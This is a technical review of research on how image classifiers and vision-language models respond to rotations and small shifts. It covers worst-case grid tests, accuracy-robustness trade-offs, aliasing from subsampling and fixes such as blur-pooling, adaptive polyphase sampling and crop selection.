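On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy under the grid search by only 1.5 points. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the grid search by 21 points without measurably changing ordinary accuracy, since the difference between 76.14% and 75.96% is within sampling error. Its main drawback was that training took about six times as long.

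Much of the ten-point loss probably occurred because random augmentation transformed every image at every training step, so the network was almost never trained on an unaltered photograph. It was more accurate on randomly transformed test images (68.60%) than on ordinary ones (65.96%). Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting, in which the network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of a test image and the most common label is used. Voting raised the same network's accuracy on the ordinary test images to 72.44%. The network could therefore correctly classify many of the photographs it had got wrong, once they looked more like its training images.

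The usual training recipe for photographs includes random crops, so the standard networks already had some augmentation. Cropping improved both accuracy and robustness. Without it, the ImageNet network's ordinary accuracy was 70.81% and its grid score was 16.52%.

### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to rotation and shift. All possible images can be sorted into sets, each containing the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one picture. If the label does not depend on the version, a classifier can ignore the version without becoming less accurate. The classifier with the lowest worst-case loss then also has the lowest ordinary loss.

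The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent any invariant classifier, and labels that stay constant over the whole range of transformations. The last assumption holds for a 6 rotated by 30 degrees but not by 180. It fails in the two-class problem that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri constructed, where the more likely label changes within the permitted distance. The theorem therefore does not apply to that problem, and accuracy and robustness do conflict there.

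Conversely, if every version of a picture occurs in the data, then for suitable loss functions only an invariant classifier can reach the lowest ordinary loss. Test accuracy and robustness would then coincide at the optimum. They can diverge on MNIST because its digits cover only a small part of the range of transformations in the grid.

Experiments with finite data partly support this. Yang and colleagues combined worst-of-10 training with a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for the original and transformed images. On SVHN, where the house numbers already vary in orientation, this raised ordinary accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13% and grid accuracy from 18.85% to 92.71%. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy rose from 9.52% to 77.47%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 92.11% to 90.41%. The grid scores may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the penalty's strength using grid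 accuracy on the test images.

Yang and colleagues also tested a network whose filters treat quarter turns and mirror images alike, and it still needed this training to be robust. It had the highest ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 93.39%, but only 16.85% under the grid search. With random rotations in training, its ordinary accuracy was 93.08% and its accuracy under the grid search was 71.64%.

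The trade-off between test accuracy and robustness is therefore avoidable, at least for transformations that don't change the label, though existing training methods sometimes produce a small one. Even without a trade-off, the two properties can differ. After worst-of-10 training, the ImageNet network's accuracy was still 23 points lower on the grid than on the ordinary test.

### Everyday risk

A grid search picks the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift, so it can exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, where nobody selects for the worst case. A single random transformation is a fairer guide, and it still lowered the standard networks' accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and 32 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only 5 points, but the error rate rose about eightfold, from 0.69% to 5.77%. The version trained on rotated digits had an error rate of 0.69% under random transformations,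 so the two networks with equal test accuracy differ on this measure too.

Random transformations can also overstate the risk. Engstrom and colleagues drew every angle up to 30 degrees with equal probability, whereas most people hold a camera nearly level. Accuracy would probably fall less under a realistic distribution of rotations and shifts, but Engstrom and colleagues didn't estimate such a distribution.

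Rotating an image cuts off its corners and may remove part of the object, but this cropping cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers put a black border around each image so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the bordered images. The standard ImageNet network then scored 73.60% on untransformed images and 15.38% under the grid, less than half the grid score without a border.

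Accuracy also depends on how the empty corners of a rotated image are filled. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated images with black corners scored 59.87% when the test images also had black corners, but 40.55% when a mirror image of the picture filled them. So part of what the network learned was specific to how the program draws rotated images, and cameras don't produce black corners. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 56.95% with black corners and 52.60% with mirrored ones.

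### Robustness to small changes in pixels

Most research on adversarial robustness concerns attacks that can alter every pixel separately, but only by a tiny amount. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on images altered in this way. Engstrom and colleagues found that it gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network had an ordinary accuracy of 98.65% but a grid score of 1.20%, far below the standard network's 26.02%. On CIFAR-10, its grid score was 6.02%, against 2.80% for the standard network, and its ordinary accuracy was 12 points lower.

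*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to tiny pixel changes conflicts with robustness to shifts in a simple two-class task, where one pixel is strongly related to the label and many others are weakly related to it. Tiny changes to all the pixels can reverse the evidence from the weakly related ones, so a classifier that is robust to these changes has to rely on the strong pixel. But a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong pixel to any of 49 positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the others.

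Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) prove a similar conflict for random rotations in *Can we have it all?*, using an artificial task with no pixel attack. Rotation does not make the task harder, since the best classifier for the unrotated data and the best classifier for the rotated data are each at least 97% accurate on their own data. But the best classifier for the unrotated data scores at most 85% on the rotated data, because it is fitted to a different orientation.

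They then trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on ordinary images, on randomly rotated images, and under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Ordinary | Random rotation up to 180° | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
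| Both at once | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then both in gradual steps | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training for robustness to rotations and pixel attacks together gave worse results on each than training for that one alone. The gradual method, which widens the range of rotations and strengthens the pixel attack in stages, improved all three figures. At least about half of the improvement came from starting with a network already trained on rotations, since that step alone gave 60.3%, 59.0% and 35.9%. As with random augmentation on ImageNet, part of the apparent trade-off came from the training method. But the best compromise was still 21 points below the best result for rotation and 8 points below the adversarially trained network's result under attack.

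Geometric and pixel-wise robustness can conflict severely in very simple classifiers. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) considers a linear classifier that is invariant to cyclic shifts. It must give every pixel the same weight, so it can separate the classes only by average brightness, which may leave a small margin for an attacker to cross. Larger networks have more ways to separate the classes. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025), convolutional networks with filters designed for rotation and scale resisted pixel attacks significantly better than standard networks, even without adversarial training. This counts against a general rule that the two kinds of robustness must conflict.

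### Rotation results from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published the 775-point test for the classifiers of 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain how large the worst-case gap is in current models. Under random rotation alone, the standard ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues tested lost 8.1 points of accuracy. In the July 2026 experiment by Jiao and colleagues, the newer ConvNeXt-B lost 8.4 points under rotation before they applied their method. The two tests may have used different angles, but the comparison gives no sign that higher accuracy has removed the problem. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) also report in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* that pretrained vision models often misclassify rotated, rescaled or slanted images.

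A change of design can nearly eliminate the accuracy loss from shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests vision transformers on the worst of 169 cyclic shifts of up to 6 pixels. The ordinary small and larger versions lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy, while the redesigned ones lost about 2% and less than 1%. But a design that helps with shifts may not help with rotation. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a layer that averages over all positions made networks more robust to shifts but gave no advantage for rotations of up to 20 degrees.

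Lindner and colleagues instead straighten the image before classifying it. Their program tries many transformations and keeps the one that makes the image look most like the training data. Because this can spoil an image that was already upright, the program changes an image only if it looks unusual. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the idea, compared that version with data augmentation on images turned by multiples of 45 degrees. Straightening, which did not require retraining the classifier, reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 72% for augmentation and 73.2% for both together.

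Many current systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, rotated pictures by 30 degrees to the left and to the right, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off. On 560 pictures, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each changed 8% of their answers. At least one of the two rotations changed the answer for 15% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 16% with Gemini. Very few pictures can have been affected by both rotations, since the 8% rates for the two directions add up to about 16%. With only two rotations per picture, this test is much milder than a grid of 775, and a denser search would probably find more changes.

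These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Many of the questions are about direction, so a rotation might legitimately change their answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out those questions and tested rotations through the full circle, and many answers to the remaining questions still changed.

An accuracy score can understate how many answers a transformation changes, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Rotation changed 12.2% of its answers. It made 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right, so the net loss was 128 right answers, about a fifth of these 652 changes.

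It is unclear whether larger models are less sensitive to altered images. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive as smaller ones. In tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, however, rotation changed 14% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 8% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if rotating one image would produce another. The best recent results on this task are for photographs. When the photographs were turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. With handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10 to 90 degrees, they scored 75.6% and 76.9% respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

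Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar content rather than comparing shapes. Gemini's score of 89.3% on printed English letters fits this. But GPT-5.2 scored only 74.3% on the same letters, no better than on the handwritten scripts, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. A model can also fail to match two shapes and still name each one correctly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* that many vision-language models could read text both upright and upside down, but almost never predicted from the upright image how it would look upside down.

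## Predictions that change when an image moves by one pixel

A one-pixel shift, unlike a 30-degree rotation, is invisible to people, but it can change a convolutional network's prediction. Azulay and Weiss tested networks of the time in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018, revised 2019) and found that a one-pixel change altered the predicted label in up to about 30% of cases. The designers of convolutional networks had expected such shifts to be harmless, because these networks apply the same small filters at every position. Fukushima wrote in the 1980s that moving a pattern did not affect the final layer's response at all in the neocognitron, a forerunner he designed.

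### Four one-pixel changes

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks trained on ImageNet. They used 1,000 randomly chosen images and four procedures:

- Cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels. Then move the square diagonally by one pixel and do the same again.
- Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random in a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and move it by one pixel.
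- Do the same, but fill the black area with averages of nearby pixels.
- Leave the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

Each image gets one fixed change, with no search for a change that fools the network. The table gives the share of images whose label changed under two of the procedures. PyTorch and Keras are software packages that supply trained networks.

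| Network | Crop | Small image on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

How often a one-pixel shift changes the label depends heavily on the test procedure. In the PyTorch networks, the label changed about three times as often for small embedded images as for crops. Much of this difference comes from the size of the embedded picture. The label changed about 10% of the time at around 220 pixels, close to the size the networks expect, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels for the more modern networks. The training images seldom show objects that small, since photographers tend to fill the frame. The 30% figure therefore applies to small pictures in large frames, and 5% to 14% is a better guide for ordinary crops.

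Training also affects how often the label changes. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same basic architecture, but the Keras version changed its label more than twice as often with crops.

A predicted label can flip because two labels were almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the top label's probability changed. For the PyTorch ResNet50, the average change was 0.04 with crops and 0.086 with small images on a black background. The outputs do fluctuate, although some flips may still come from near-ties.

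### Subsampling and aliasing

When an image moves by one pixel, the responses of a convolutional filter move by one place and otherwise stay the same. If the network adds up the responses over all positions, as many networks do just before choosing a label, the total should not change. But most networks also subsample between layers to save computation, for example by keeping only every second value in each direction.

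Suppose a filter responds with 1 at the centre of a dog's nose and 0 everywhere else, and the network keeps only the even positions. The sum of the kept values is 1 if the nose is at an even position and 0 if it is at an odd one. Repeated subsampling makes this worse. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a factor of 60 overall, so exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 3,600.

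Subsampling is harmless if the responses vary smoothly enough. According to the sampling theorem, a signal can be rebuilt from its samples if there are at least two of them for every cycle of its highest frequency. Let $r(x)$ be the filter's response at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the network keeps. If the theorem's condition holds, then

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i),$$

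where $B$ is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

where $K$ is the same for every kept position. The sum on the left does not change when the image moves, so the sum of the kept values cannot change either.

When the samples are too far apart, fine detail turns into false coarse detail. This is called aliasing, and it is also why wheels in films sometimes seem to spin backwards. The standard remedy is to blur the signal before subsampling. Azulay and Weiss use seven numbers to show why that is not enough in a neural network:

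| Step | Signal | Its sum | Same signal, shifted by one | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Apply a ReLU with a threshold of 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

Without the blur, the sums would already be 0 and 1 after subsampling. The blur keeps them equal until the ReLU, the step in most convolutional networks that replaces negative values with zero. A standard ReLU would first subtract the 5 and leave a 1 where the table has a 6, but the sums would still differ. The ReLU creates sharp detail that the coarser grid can't represent. Because every ReLU can do this, blurring the original image cannot protect the later layers.

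Sensitivity to a one-pixel shift increases with network depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers, the shift changed fewer than 5% of the predicted labels at the early layers but more at the deeper ones.

### Blurring inside the network

Zhang put the blur inside the network, just before each subsampling step. The usual step, max-pooling, takes the larger of two neighbouring values and then moves on two places. It turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the signal moves by one place, the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang's version takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and only then discards every second value. The two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other and have the same sum.

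Zhang retrained several ImageNet networks with this change in 2019. Consistency here compares two randomly shifted crops of the same image.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 56.58% | 78.18% | 82.51% |
| ResNet34 | 73.30% | 74.20% | 87.56% | 89.49% |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 73.36% | 74.05% | 89.24% | 91.35% |
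| ResNet50 | 76.16% | 77.04% | 89.20% | 91.31% |
| ResNet101 | 77.37% | 77.92% | 89.81% | 91.74% |

Accuracy and consistency both rose, but not in proportion. AlexNet's consistency rose by 4.3 points while its accuracy did not change. Blurring ResNet50 raised its consistency more than three times as much as doubling its number of layers did, but raised its accuracy somewhat less. Accuracy does not determine consistency even among the original networks, since ResNet34 and VGG16 were equally accurate but differed by 1.7 points in consistency.

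On CIFAR-10, the benefit of blurring depended on whether the training images included shifted ones. For a VGG network trained without shifted images, the strongest blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. With shifted images in training, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on shifted test images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

Zhang also let training adjust the weights of the blur. Accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for a five-value blur. A network could learn to blur properly, but ordinary training does little to encourage this because it rewards only correct labels. The explanation for dropout is much the same, since its penalty doesn't compare an image with its shifted copy.

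These networks were still far from invariant. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks on small embedded pictures, a one-pixel shift changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps, as in the seven-number example.

The position of the blur also matters. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, point to the shortcuts that carry features past several layers in a ResNet. Some of these shortcuts subsample with filters that cover a single position. Such filters can't learn to blur, even with data augmentation, because they never combine neighbouring positions. With fixed blurs at these points and strong augmentation, a ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet and improved on all 15 types of corruption in a standard test, which covers noise, blur and weather but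 not one-pixel shifts.

### Exact invariance

A network that never subsamples avoids the problem completely. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but only the one without subsampling predicted the same label under every shift, even for small images on a black background, which were not in its training data. But Zhang estimates that removing the subsampling from a VGG network would multiply the computation by 4 in its second stage and by 256 in its fifth.

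*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), by Chaman and Dokmanić, introduces adaptive polyphase sampling, which still subsamples but chooses which values to keep. When taking every second value, one can take either the even or the odd positions (four choices in two dimensions). The method takes the set with the greatest overall magnitude. In the dog's-nose example, that set always contains the 1, so the total is 1 wherever the nose is. This gives perfect invariance to cyclic shifts without blurring, though blurring still helps accuracy.

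That guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* compares a model that has it with a vision transformer redesigned to handle fractions of a pixel as well. A vision transformer compares patches of the image in a step called attention. The redesign uses a form of attention whose weights are sums over all positions, so they stay the same when the image moves. It also replaces the nonlinear steps. The network interpolates extra values between the existing ones, applies the nonlinearity, filters out the fine detail this has created, and returns to the original grid. The ImageNet results below are all for cyclic shifts.

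| XCiT-Small, a vision transformer | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Correct under all 169 whole-pixel shifts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1–81.3% | 487 hours |

The last accuracy range covers both the whole-pixel grid and a separate half-pixel grid. The original and alias-free networks are equally accurate within sampling error, but their worst-case accuracies differ by about ten points. The alias-free network took seven times as long to train, mainly because of the extra interpolation and filtering.

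### Realistic shifts in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and other networks

Cameras don't produce cyclic shifts, so in 2024 Shifman and Weiss tested networks on realistic shifts, made by moving a crop within a larger image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed visible in every crop, so a missing object cannot explain the failures.

Shifman and Weiss checked whether each photograph's label stayed the same under every allowed shift. They also used the features that a network computes before it assigns a label to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether shifting the photograph changed the match. This "nearest neighbour" test is relevant because many systems use a large network's features directly, for example to search for similar images.

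DINOv2 was trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP on two billion captioned images. AFC is a version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T redesigned to prevent aliasing. The other networks in the table were trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervised learning.

| Network | Accuracy | Same nearest neighbour, 1 pixel | Same label, 1 pixel | Same label, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
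| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 46.33% | 86.45% | 69.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% | 59.16% | 89.79% | 75.18% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 65.58% | 94.35% | 85.65% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 57.01% | 85.37% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 62.42% | 93.45% | 84.16% |
| AFC | 74.91% | 89.77% | 97.28% | 87.67% |

DINOv2 was the most accurate model, but for more than a third of the photographs, some one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour. AFC was nine points less accurate, but its nearest neighbour changed far less often. Although AFC is designed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts, it still failed on about one photograph in ten when the shift was realistic.

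DINOv2 trails AFC by 27 points on nearest neighbours but by less than 4 on labels. The nearest-neighbour test is strict because several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar to the query image, so a tiny change in the features can alter which one ranks first. A new nearest neighbour shows that the features changed, which may matter for a system that relies on them, but it is not necessarily a mistake.

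Among the three ordinary supervised networks, the more accurate ones are also more robust in every column, with ConvNeXt-L first on both measures and ResNet50 last. This partly supports the view that better classifiers are more stable. But AFC is less accurate than all three, and its predicted label changes less often than theirs.

The nine-point gap in accuracy between DINOv2 and AFC is larger than the loss caused by AFC's design, since DINOv2 also had far more training data. AFC is 3.4 points less accurate than ConvNeXt-T, the network it is based on, and each accuracy, measured on 1,000 photographs, has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Shifman and Weiss also cite AFC's original paper, which reports an accuracy of 82.11% on all 50,000 validation images.

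A single random shift is much less harmful than the worst of several. DINOv2's prediction stayed the same under 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts. If that figure and its accuracy of 84.11% apply to the same photographs, the inequality that links accuracy and consistency implies that its accuracy after such a shift is at least 81.7%. So a random one-pixel shift reduces DINOv2's accuracy only slightly on average, even though it changes the prediction for some images.

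### Choosing the crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss also offer a remedy that leaves the network as it is. The program does the following:

1. It slides a 140-pixel window over the 224-pixel image, which gives 85 × 85 = 7,225 crops.
2. It computes a score for each crop from the pixels inside it.
3. Among the crops that score higher than their eight neighbours, it picks the one with the highest score.
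4. It gives only that crop to the network.

When the image moves by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, shifted by one position and with the same scores. The same crop is usually selected, so the network receives identical pixels and gives the same prediction, even if the network itself is sensitive to small shifts. The score doesn't need to indicate where the object is. One version multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers and takes the remainder after a division, which doesn't help locate the object but always gives identical crops the same score.

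The method can fail only if the winning crop lies near the edge, where a shift can remove it or bring in a crop with a higher score. For images $n$ pixels wide, crops $k$ pixels wide and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the chance that every shift leads to the same crop is at least

$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2,$$

provided that the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. With the values above and a one-pixel shift, this is $(83/87)^2$, or 91%. The shifted images together contain 87 positions in each direction, and 83 of them occur in every image. The measured results are better than the guarantee, because a network often gives the same answer for two different crops. These are the figures for the random scores:

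| Network | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Same nearest neighbour, before | Same nearest neighbour, after | Same label, before | Same label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 82.66% | 62.42% | 94.73% | 93.45% | 98.68% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 67.77% | 57.01% | 95.15% | 85.37% | 97.91% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 78.10% | 65.58% | 94.48% | 94.35% | 98.28% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% | 73.31% | 59.16% | 93.47% | 89.79% | 97.70% |

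Retraining is unnecessary because image classifiers are usually trained on random crops and can often recognize an object from part of the image. Accuracy falls because the chosen crop covers only 39% of the image. The loss was about 1.5 points for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP but about 5 for the two ConvNeXt networks. A larger crop would reduce this loss but leave fewer positions to choose from. With a 200-pixel crop, the guarantee drops from 91% to 73%.

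The guarantee is only 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels, and it does not cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel, because these change the pixel values and therefore the scores. The guarantee is 100% for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, because the shifted image contains the same set of wrap-around crops. DINOv2 then scored 83.93%, compared with 84.1% without the method. The method does not make the network itself more invariant, and it would not help against rotation, because a rotated image does not contain the same crops.

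### Averaging over positions, and vision-language models

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (April 2026) examines another source of sensitivity: the final layers of the 2014 network VGG-16, which have separate weights for each position in the image. The study's "Final" version replaces these layers with an average over all positions, followed by one small layer. "Multi" takes such averages at several depths, and "Flat" does the same but also keeps information about position. The researchers trained all of them on 160 ImageNet classes and shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels.

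| Version of VGG-16 | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean relative loss from shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 0.09 |
| Multi | 63.6% | 0.05 |
| Final | 66.4% | 0.06 |
| Flat | 67% | 0.09 |

Multi was about as accurate as the original, but shifting the images reduced its accuracy by little more than half as much. Flat was the most accurate and lost as much from shifting as the original. The researchers filled the edges with copies of the same picture, which made each shift cyclic, so the gains may be smaller with a real camera.

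Averaging did not help with rotation, where Multi had the lowest accuracy of the four versions. The original and Flat also did slightly better when the picture shrank. Zhang's blur had helped with more kinds of change. In short clips of a gradually rotating picture, the rate at which ResNet50 changed its label between successive frames fell from 6.8% to 5.7% with the blur. In clips where the scale changed, it fell from 11.3% to 9.5%. The blur probably helped more widely because it makes the features less sensitive to any small movement, whereas averaging discards only position.

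Averaging also does not remove the aliasing. In a test on MNIST, accuracy peaked when the digit was shifted by a multiple of the pooling size and fell in between.

Small shifts also affect models that answer questions about pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers when a picture moved by a few pixels. Newer models have since replaced both, and there seem to be no published one-pixel results for the models of late 2026. Even a stable answer would not show that a shift had no effect on the model. Wani and colleagues report that a vision-language model's internal features can change while its answer stays the same, much as DINOv2 often kept its label when its nearest neighbour changed.

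## What ordinary test sets leave out

A network that fails on tilted digits or oddly placed objects can still score 99% on a test set, because the test set may contain very few of them. Test accuracy is an average that weights each condition by how often it occurs in the data.

### Test error as a weighted average

Suppose that every image has a nuisance value $\theta$, such as the tilt of a handwritten digit or the side from which the photographer saw a chair. Let $e(\theta)$ be the classifier's error rate on images with that value, and $p_{\text{test}}(\theta)$ their share of the data from which the test set comes. The expected test error is

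$$E_{\text{test}} = \sum_\theta p_{\text{test}}(\theta)\, e(\theta).$$

In use, the same conditions may occur with different frequencies, $p_{\text{use}}(\theta)$. If nothing else changes, the error changes by

$$E_{\text{use}} - E_{\text{test}} = \sum_\theta \big[p_{\text{use}}(\theta) - p_{\text{test}}(\theta)\big]\, e(\theta).$$

Both sets of frequencies add up to 1, so the difference is zero if the error rate is the same in every condition. Test accuracy is misleading only if the frequencies change and the classifier does better in some conditions than in others.

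Here are two invented classifiers. The rare conditions make up 0.1% of the test data but 10% of the images in use.

| | Error, usual conditions | Error, rare conditions | Test error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even classifier | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| Uneven classifier | 0.9% | 100% | 1.00% | 10.81% |

The uneven classifier gets every image wrong in the rare conditions, which lowers its test accuracy by 0.1 points, or ten images in 10,000. The standard error of a 99% accuracy measured on 10,000 images is also 0.1 points, so the drop is no larger than ordinary sampling noise. In use, the same weakness lowers accuracy by about 10 points.

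Failures on all ten images would be easy to notice if someone had marked those ten images, but most test sets record only the correct label. The formula also fits the 2016 dropout result, because fairly upright digits make up nearly all of the MNIST average.

Fawzi and Frossard proposed a robustness score in which the tester chooses how much weight each transformation gets. Improbable transformations still affect the score only slightly, so it can also hide rare failures.

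### Combinations, single views and larger samples

Conditions also combine. Six nuisance factors, say tilt, size, position, viewpoint, lighting and background, with five levels each would make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, more than the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, but only 50 for each of its 1,000 classes. Some failures can occur only in particular combinations, as they did when Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted digits together, and most of those combinations never appear in the test.

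A test set also usually shows each object only once. One classifier might misread 10% of objects from every angle and read the rest correctly from every angle. Another might misread every object, but only from 10% of angles. Both have an expected test accuracy of 90%. The first has a worst-case robustness of 90% and never changes its label as an object turns, while the second has a worst-case robustness of zero. A test with one picture per object cannot distinguish them because it doesn't check the same object from different angles.

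Collecting more images from the same source does not help, because the rare conditions still make up the same share of the test set. With a million test images, about 1,000 would come from the rare conditions, and the standard error of the uneven classifier's score would shrink to 0.01 points. The score would settle even closer to 99.0%, while the accuracy in use would still be 89.2%.

### How photographers' habits shape ImageNet

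The positions and sizes of objects in ImageNet reflect how people take photographs. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers. Almost every picture was a close-up with the dog's face in the centre, so the positions of the eyes and the distances between them varied little. Statistical tests on the other categories also showed strong biases in where objects appear and how large they are. A network can fit such pictures perfectly even if it is stable only for dogs of roughly that size and position.

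Azulay and Weiss scored 1,000 validation images by how typical they were. They correlated each image's ResNet50 features with those of every training image and averaged the ten highest correlations. A centred close-up of a dog scores high, while the same dog photographed from a distance among other objects scores low.

A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the predicted label for the most typical images, but the chance of a change approached 30% for the least typical. The images were ordinary crops like those the networks had trained on, so small pictures in black frames can't explain the difference. Three networks had similar failure rates at each level of typicality. Zhang's blurred networks followed the same pattern, with up to a 20% chance of a changed label for atypical images.

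Atypical images may be harder to classify, with two labels so nearly tied that any small change switches the prediction. This probably explains part of their instability, since a network's low confidence in an image also predicted instability in other networks. But confidence seemed to be a weaker predictor than typicality, and the average change in the top label's probability also depended strongly on typicality. The earlier test with embedded pictures is closer to a controlled experiment because it compared the same photographs at different sizes.

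The same kinds of photographers took the validation and training images, so the test average mostly reflects pictures on which the network is stable. Searching the web for more pictures would not easily correct this. *OOWL500* (2021) explains that large numbers of photographs with poor lighting or uncommon views are hard to collect "in the wild". The paper instead returns to the laboratory and uses drones to photograph objects from a planned set of positions.

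### The limits of data augmentation

Data augmentation changes how often different conditions appear in the training set, and it helps mainly in the conditions it adds. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full from partial invariance, either of which a network might learn from the random crops in standard ImageNet training. A fully invariant network gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble the training images. Both reduce the training loss equally, because it is computed only on such patterns.

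Azulay and Weiss trained three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 to see which kind of invariance augmentation produces. One was trained without augmentation, one on images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on images enlarged and cropped. Augmentation made a network more stable mainly when the test images were transformed in the same way as its training images. They found no sign that the networks had become invariant to shifts in general.

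Robustness may not carry over from one class to another. In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify people from photographs of their faces. The training pictures showed some people in both ordinary and transformed versions, and the others only in ordinary ones. The researchers then tested the network on transformed pictures of the second group.

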